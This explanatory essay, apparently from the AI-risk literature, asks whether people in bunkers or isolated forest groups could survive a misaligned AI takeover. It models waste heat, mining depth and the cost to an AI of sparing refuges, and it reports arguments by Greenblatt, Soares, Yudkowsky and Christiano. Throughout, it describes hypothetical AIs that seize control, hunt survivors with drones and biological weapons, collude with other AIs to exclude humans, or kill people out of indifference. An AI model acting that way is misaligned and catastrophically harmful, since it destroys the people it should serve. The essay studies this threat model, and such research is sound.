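The air would probably stay breathable until heat had made the surface uninhabitable. Burning all the coal that Nachtrieb and Smith list, nearly 21 trillion tonnes, would use up only about 3% of the atmosphere's oxygen. If all the resulting carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would reach about 0.7%, slightly above the usual workplace limit of 0.5%. People could survive breathing that much, but not the greenhouse warming it would cause. The air could become unbreathable sooner if an AI deliberately removed the oxygen to prevent corrosion, as one of the forecasting teams imagined.

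If a refuge closed its vents to keep out bad air and had no equipment to remove carbon dioxide, the gas would soon build up. In the 20-metre sphere, 100 people would raise it to 3%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in less than three weeks.

Deep pits need constant pumping to keep them dry, and the pumping can lower the water table for kilometres around. A refuge's well might therefore run dry long before the pit reached the refuge. Recycling water would help. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water, but the equipment needs power and spare parts.

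### How the order depends on growth

The table shows the timing of the main dangers in years from the start of growth, assuming that energy use, drilling and mining all double at the same pace. The drilling row gives the time until a one-hectare refuge has a 50% chance of being hit, starting from the official 2023 drilling rate in the Delaware Basin.

| Event | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 9 months |
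|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest-lasting commercial stores run out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drill hits refuge in an oil basin (even chance) | 205 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Surface warms by 6 °C | 270 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Surface warms by 12 °C | 300 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Surface averages 57 °C | 365 | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Machines strip the top 10 metres of land | 295 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| Machines reach 500 metres everywhere | 465 | 39 | 20 | 16 |

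Refuges that depend on stored food run out of it before the heat ends them at every one of these growth rates. The economy would have to double every six months to cause 12 °C of warming within five years. It would have to double about every five weeks to cause that warming before a shelter with one year of food ran out. Even people who expect growth that fast don't expect it to begin on the day of a takeover.

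For people living off the land, heat usually comes before excavation if growth is fast. With yearly doubling, 12 °C of warming arrives about five years before machines have stripped the top ten metres of land. The gap might be smaller, because Binder expects the first two doublings of electricity to take about six years. That would delay the warming until about year 14, still slightly before the digging, even if mining were not delayed.

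With a doubling time of 30 years, warming and excavation become dangerous at almost the same time. Warming depends on the economy's current energy use, whereas excavation adds up over the whole period. When growth is slower, more digging has therefore been done by the time energy use reaches a given level.

Whether heat or excavation comes first also depends on how much energy the economy uses per tonne it digs. The world now uses about 1,700 kilowatt-hours per tonne of material it extracts. With yearly doubling, an economy that used less than about 70 kilowatt-hours per tonne would finish stripping the top ten metres before the surface had warmed by 12 °C. Digging and grinding alone would stay below that limit. Smelting the aluminium in average rock takes about 1,200 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, so an AI that also smelted even a twentieth of the aluminium would exceed the limit.

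### When digging would be the cause of death

Excavation becomes the main danger if growth stops before the planet gets too hot. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) discusses ten projections of the next 1,000 years, including some in which the world uses less energy than it does today. Their range suggests that an economy can spread without using ever more energy. Whether an AI would choose such a path depends on its goals. It might also stop growing on Earth to avoid the heat and expand in space instead.

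The table shows what would happen on Earth if energy use and mining both stopped growing at the level in the left column.

| Level, as a multiple of today's | Surface warming from waste heat | Years to strip the top 10 metres | Years to strip the top kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 °C | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 °C | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 °C | 40 | 4,000 |

People could live with waste heat at 100 times its present level, though greenhouse gases might warm the planet much more if the AI burned coal. An isolated people would then lose its land to mines, factories and roads long before the machines had stripped every continent. Most of its members would go hungry as the forest shrank, and few would be killed by the digging machines themselves.

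A deep bunker in barren granite would be safe from digging for thousands of years at that level, far longer than its pumps and lamps would probably last. Digging would kill its occupants only if they kept everything working for all that time, or if the AI happened to excavate that mountain early.

Refuges in old mines are the most likely to be dug up while people are still alive inside. If iron mining doubled every year until it reached 100 times today's rate and then held steady, it would exhaust the known ore in about nine years. By then, waste heat would have warmed the planet by little more than a degree, and a group with ten years of food would still have some left.

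## Whether an AI would spare a refuge it had found

An AI that detects people in an old mine doesn't have to dig there. Whether it spares a refuge depends on what it would lose by doing so and on whether it gives any weight to the people inside. Most of the dispute is about whether a misaligned superintelligence would be completely indifferent to them.

### The cost of a detour

Suppose an AI left a cubic kilometre of rock around each of 1,000 refuges. The top kilometre of rock under the world's land has a volume of 149 million cubic kilometres, so the AI would give up

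1,000 ÷ 149,000,000 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶,

or about seven millionths of it. That is 2.7 trillion tonnes, as much as people now extract in 27 years. But if mining doubled every year until the whole layer was gone, the machines would dig that much in the last five minutes.

A block a kilometre high with vertical sides might collapse once machines had dug away everything around it. Sides sloping at 45 degrees would raise its volume to about 4.3 cubic kilometres, and the blocks for 1,000 refuges would then make up 29 millionths of the layer. Shallow refuges need much less rock. Cubes 100 metres wide around each of Switzerland's 370,000 shelters would total at most 370 cubic kilometres.

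People who live off the land need far more room. If each of the world's 196 or so uncontacted groups needed 950 square kilometres, the minimum that the Halmahera figures imply, their territories would cover about an eighth of one per cent of all land. The rock beneath those territories, to a depth of one kilometre, would have nearly 190 times the volume of the blocks around the 1,000 bunkers.

To keep the people in a refuge alive, an AI would have to do more than leave the surrounding rock unmined. Nearby pits could still drain a bunker's groundwater, and waste heat would kill a forest that no machine entered as soon as any other. The AI would also have to supply the people or limit its waste heat. Supplying them would take little energy. Lamps to grow food for 100 people in each of 1,000 refuges would use 800 megawatts, or 0.004% of present world energy use. Limiting waste heat would constrain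 the AI far more, since keeping it to 100 times today's level would mean that the AI had to stop increasing its energy use on Earth after fewer than seven doublings.

Moving the occupants might use fewer resources than going around them. If the AI built 100 people a new shelter weighing 80,000 tonnes, as much as a solid ball of concrete with a radius of 20 metres, the shelter would have about 1/34,000 of the weight of the cubic kilometre of rock. An AI that cared slightly about people might move them out of their refuge and then mine it.

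### What a month's delay would cost

In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a truly indifferent AI with full control would end up killing everyone, but he argues that keeping people alive would take so few resources that a very weak motive could be enough. He expects that keeping them alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Even a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually obtain by well under a billionth.

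Even a patient AI would lose something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. A probe that left now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are about 16.5 billion light-years away today. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by roughly one light-year, so the reachable volume shrinks by 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay shrinks it by one part in 66 billion, which is well within Greenblatt's limit.

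The table converts several delays into numbers of stars, assuming 20 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The detour causes a five-minute delay if the economy doubles yearly and losing seven millionths of the rock shrinks the economy by the same fraction. The other delays are the upper ends of what Greenblatt thinks probable. In a comment on his notes, he wrote that keeping the Earth intact and growing in space instead would probably cause a delay of less than a year, and at most about three.

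| What the AI preserves | Delay | Share of reachable volume lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock around 1,000 refuges | 5 minutes | 1 in 570 trillion | 3.5 million |
| People, in shelters it builds | 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 30 billion |
| A living Earth | 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 360 billion |

Greenblatt describes how the AI might expand at full speed until it can build the shelters, pause as necessary while it moves people in, and then finish expanding, even if that destroys the biosphere outside.

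### A tiny share or billions of stars

The same loss can be described as one part in 66 billion or as 30 billion stars. Whether an AI would accept it to spare a refuge depends on whether the AI cares about the fraction lost or the number of stars lost.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might still use every star for something it preferred more. The reader gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

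Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means something stronger, an AI's willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much else it could do with that share. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. He finds the stronger kind of care plausible because people have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

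Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) against the claim that an AI would spare the Earth merely because the solar system is large and the AI would give up little of it. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. His wealth lets him do so but doesn't make him want to. The argument works against that claim but not against Greenblatt's case, because Greenblatt assumes the AI has some motive to spare the Earth and asks how strong it has to be.

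Whether an AI would spare people depends heavily on the kind of care it has for them. A reader on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to save them. At the star counts in the table, however, this AI would wait only about 12 minutes to save all of humanity. It would not even make the detour, because sparing 1,000 refuges with 100 people each would be worth 100 stars to it, and the detour would lose it 3.5 million stars.

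### How likely slight regard is

In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that a faint preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to spare people. He guessed that killing them would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, so a tiny preference against human survival could also be decisive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers and respecting gods that most of the spenders don't believe in. He also argued that preferences form messily, and said he knew of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

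*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI might have this regard because it picked up some human attitudes. These could come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, as today's language models are trained, or from a partly successful attempt at alignment. The essay compares this to how people would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took trivial resources.

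Soares replied that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing the people who exist now.

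Soares and Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its most painful parasites. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. It might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They use these cases to illustrate that there are many ways to care slightly, very few of which lead to a good future.

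This is a strong argument against expecting a good future, but a weaker one against expecting survival. Several of the examples leave people alive, in a small artificial world or under strange rules. For someone in a bunker, even a bad life in an enclosure would be very different from being killed by an excavator. One of Soares's readers also described a motive that could apply to refuges, a general respect for the boundaries of existing beings. An AI with this motive might never create a human, yet leave a sealed bunker alone because people were living in it.

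Human behavior doesn't settle whether an AI would spare a refuge, because a society can care about heritage in general and still fail to protect a particular site. People spend money on creatures that can't repay them, but Rio Tinto blasted the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge for ore worth about four days of its earnings.

Greenblatt puts the chance of some small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20%, so the chance that it exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Counting deliberate killing and the takeover itself, he puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to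 die on average.

These figures assume that a takeover has happened. Extinction here means that everyone dies within 300 years, so a bunker that lasted longer would prevent it even if the bunker failed later. Greenblatt called the notes "pretty low-effort". In the comments, he raised his estimates for industrial expansion to about 35% for the death of more than half of humanity and 25% for something like extinction.

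The reader who proposed the points gave a much lower chance of even slight care, at most 10 to 15%. The reader attributed only about 1% to preferences the AI picked up in training, because developers who managed to instil real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Soares and Yudkowsky are more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It* calls survival technically possible but holds that an AI is "overwhelmingly" more likely to kill everyone. Nobody can measure how much a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet would care about humans, so the spread between 10% and 85% mostly reflects different views of how AI training shapes goals.

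### Bargains and threats

An AI with no regard for people might spare them if it gained something by doing so. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that chooses between trading with people and robbing them. The AI restrains itself when people can credibly punish it. It also pays people in advance for their goods if they would otherwise produce only enough to live on. The occupants of a refuge can't punish anyone, and they probably make nothing that the AI's own factories can't make more efficiently.

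An AI might spare people because others would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who valued them. It might also engage in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. For instance, a human civilisation that had kept control of its AI might reward AIs that it predicted would spare people. In the comments, Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile to spend more than a ten-billionth of the AI's resources on human survival. The estimate applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

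The reader with the lower estimates gave all of these trades together a chance of 6 to 11%. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. This would not protect a refuge, because the AI could scan the occupants' brains, let their bodies die and mine the rock. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would take few additional resources, and that an AI trying to respect their wishes would probably not scan them against their will.

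Soares also suggests that even a cautious AI might want the last survivors dead, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks taking them apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this. A reader replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. Christiano likewise estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources.

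A bunker would threaten an AI less than a country would. A hundred people without a chip factory or a large power station couldn't train a superintelligence, though they might have kept a copy of an older AI. A few sensors at the door would show whether they were building anything. But an AI can monitor only the refuges it has found, so one guarding against rivals would have a reason to search for the rest.

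### How cheap sparing could fail

Greenblatt's 20% covers several ways in which an AI could have a slight motive to keep people alive and still kill them, including impatience. He thinks a small motive could fail if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it valued. Even an AI that still valued a result half as much if it came 58,000 years later would lose about a millionth from a month's delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which is ordinary for human investors, it would lose about 0.25%.

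The five-minute detour around 1,000 refuges would cost the same investor only about three ten-millionths. An impatient AI might therefore refuse to preserve the Earth but still dig around a bunker. Greenblatt adds that impatience usually makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from distant resources and has more reason to accept a deal with people now.

Races between AIs are more dangerous. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If two AI economies double every year and one pauses for a month, the other ends up about 6% larger. If they double every week, the other ends up about 20 times larger. The rivals could agree to pause together, but another of Soares's readers pointed out that AIs could divide everything between themselves and leave people out of the agreement. In a war, an AI might mistake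 a powered underground chamber for a rival's hidden computers and destroy it without checking.

A priority can also be too small for anyone to act on. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny aims that would take few resources but have nothing to do with their other work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers it "plausible but unlikely" that such an AI would care slightly but never get around to helping. A critic in the comments suggests that an AI might care just as much about a vast number of other things. If a million of them each required a month's pause, the pauses would total about 83,000 years unless they could overlap.

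Refuges are easier to neglect than cities because an AI could protect a large city with one decision but would have to find and identify each hidden bunker separately. Another reader worried that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, in which case its protection would take far more resources because it would have to preserve whole ecosystems. That would reduce an uncontacted people's chances of keeping their forest to themselves, though a bunker doesn't need an ecosystem.

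Mining machines could also kill people whom the AI would have preferred to spare. A digger following a map of ore would not stop at an unexplained hollow unless it had been programmed to. If the AI recognised 90% of 1,000 refuges in advance, its machines would dig through the other 100 as if they were ordinary rock. At one day per hollow, a million drills would take nearly three years to check a billion suspicious gravity readings. Repeat readings would rule out most of them first, but the AI would still have to start checking well before the digging began.

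### Whether it helps to be found

Stories of AI takeover differ on what happens to survivors. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes a well-known scenario in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The essay expresses doubt that the weapons would work so well. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines an AI that also uses biological weapons but eventually confines the few survivors to managed environments. An AI that found a refuge would kill the people inside in the first story, but in the second it might save a group that was starving.

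The choice between hiding and making contact can be written as a short sum. Let c be the chance that the AI has enough regard for people to protect those it finds, and h the chance that it would kill them. Let a be the chance that a hidden refuge survives under the protective AI, and b the chance that it survives under the hostile one. If the AI is indifferent, being found makes no difference. Making contact therefore changes the occupants' chance of survival by

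c × (1 − a) − h × b.

Suppose a hidden refuge has an even chance of surviving under either AI. Greenblatt gives a rough figure of 70% for c, and his estimate of the chance that AIs would actively want to kill or harm most people, 8%, can serve as h. With these values, contact raises the refuge's chance of survival by 31 percentage points. If c is only 10%, the gain shrinks to one point. If c is 10% and h is 20%, because the AI fears a rival, contact lowers the chance by five points.

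The result changes if industrial expansion continues until no hidden refuge is left. Both a and b then fall to zero, and the gain from contact is c. Hiding from a hostile AI would still give the occupants extra years but wouldn't save them. Hiding from an indifferent AI would gain them even less, since its machines would mine the rock whether or not it knew about the people. Hiding would at most delay a drill that the AI might otherwise have sent to investigate a hollow.

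An AI that cared only slightly about people might kill a well-hidden group by accident. If it paused digging for a month to move survivors into shelters, a month would be too short for even a coarse gravity survey. The AI could start the survey earlier, but it might instead rely on old records and a broadcast asking people to come out. A group that left no records and ignored the broadcast would still be underground when the digging resumed.

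People can come out of hiding more easily than they can go back, so the timing of contact matters. An AI has more reason to kill people who might resist while it is still vulnerable during a takeover than after it has secured control. Staying hidden through the conflict and making contact before the surface becomes uninhabitable would reduce the danger from both. A group that ran out of food before then would have to decide sooner.

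The occupants would also need a way to tell what kind of AI they faced. With a radio receiver, they could learn how it was treating people elsewhere without transmitting anything, though the aerial would probably have to reach the surface, where a survey drone might spot it.
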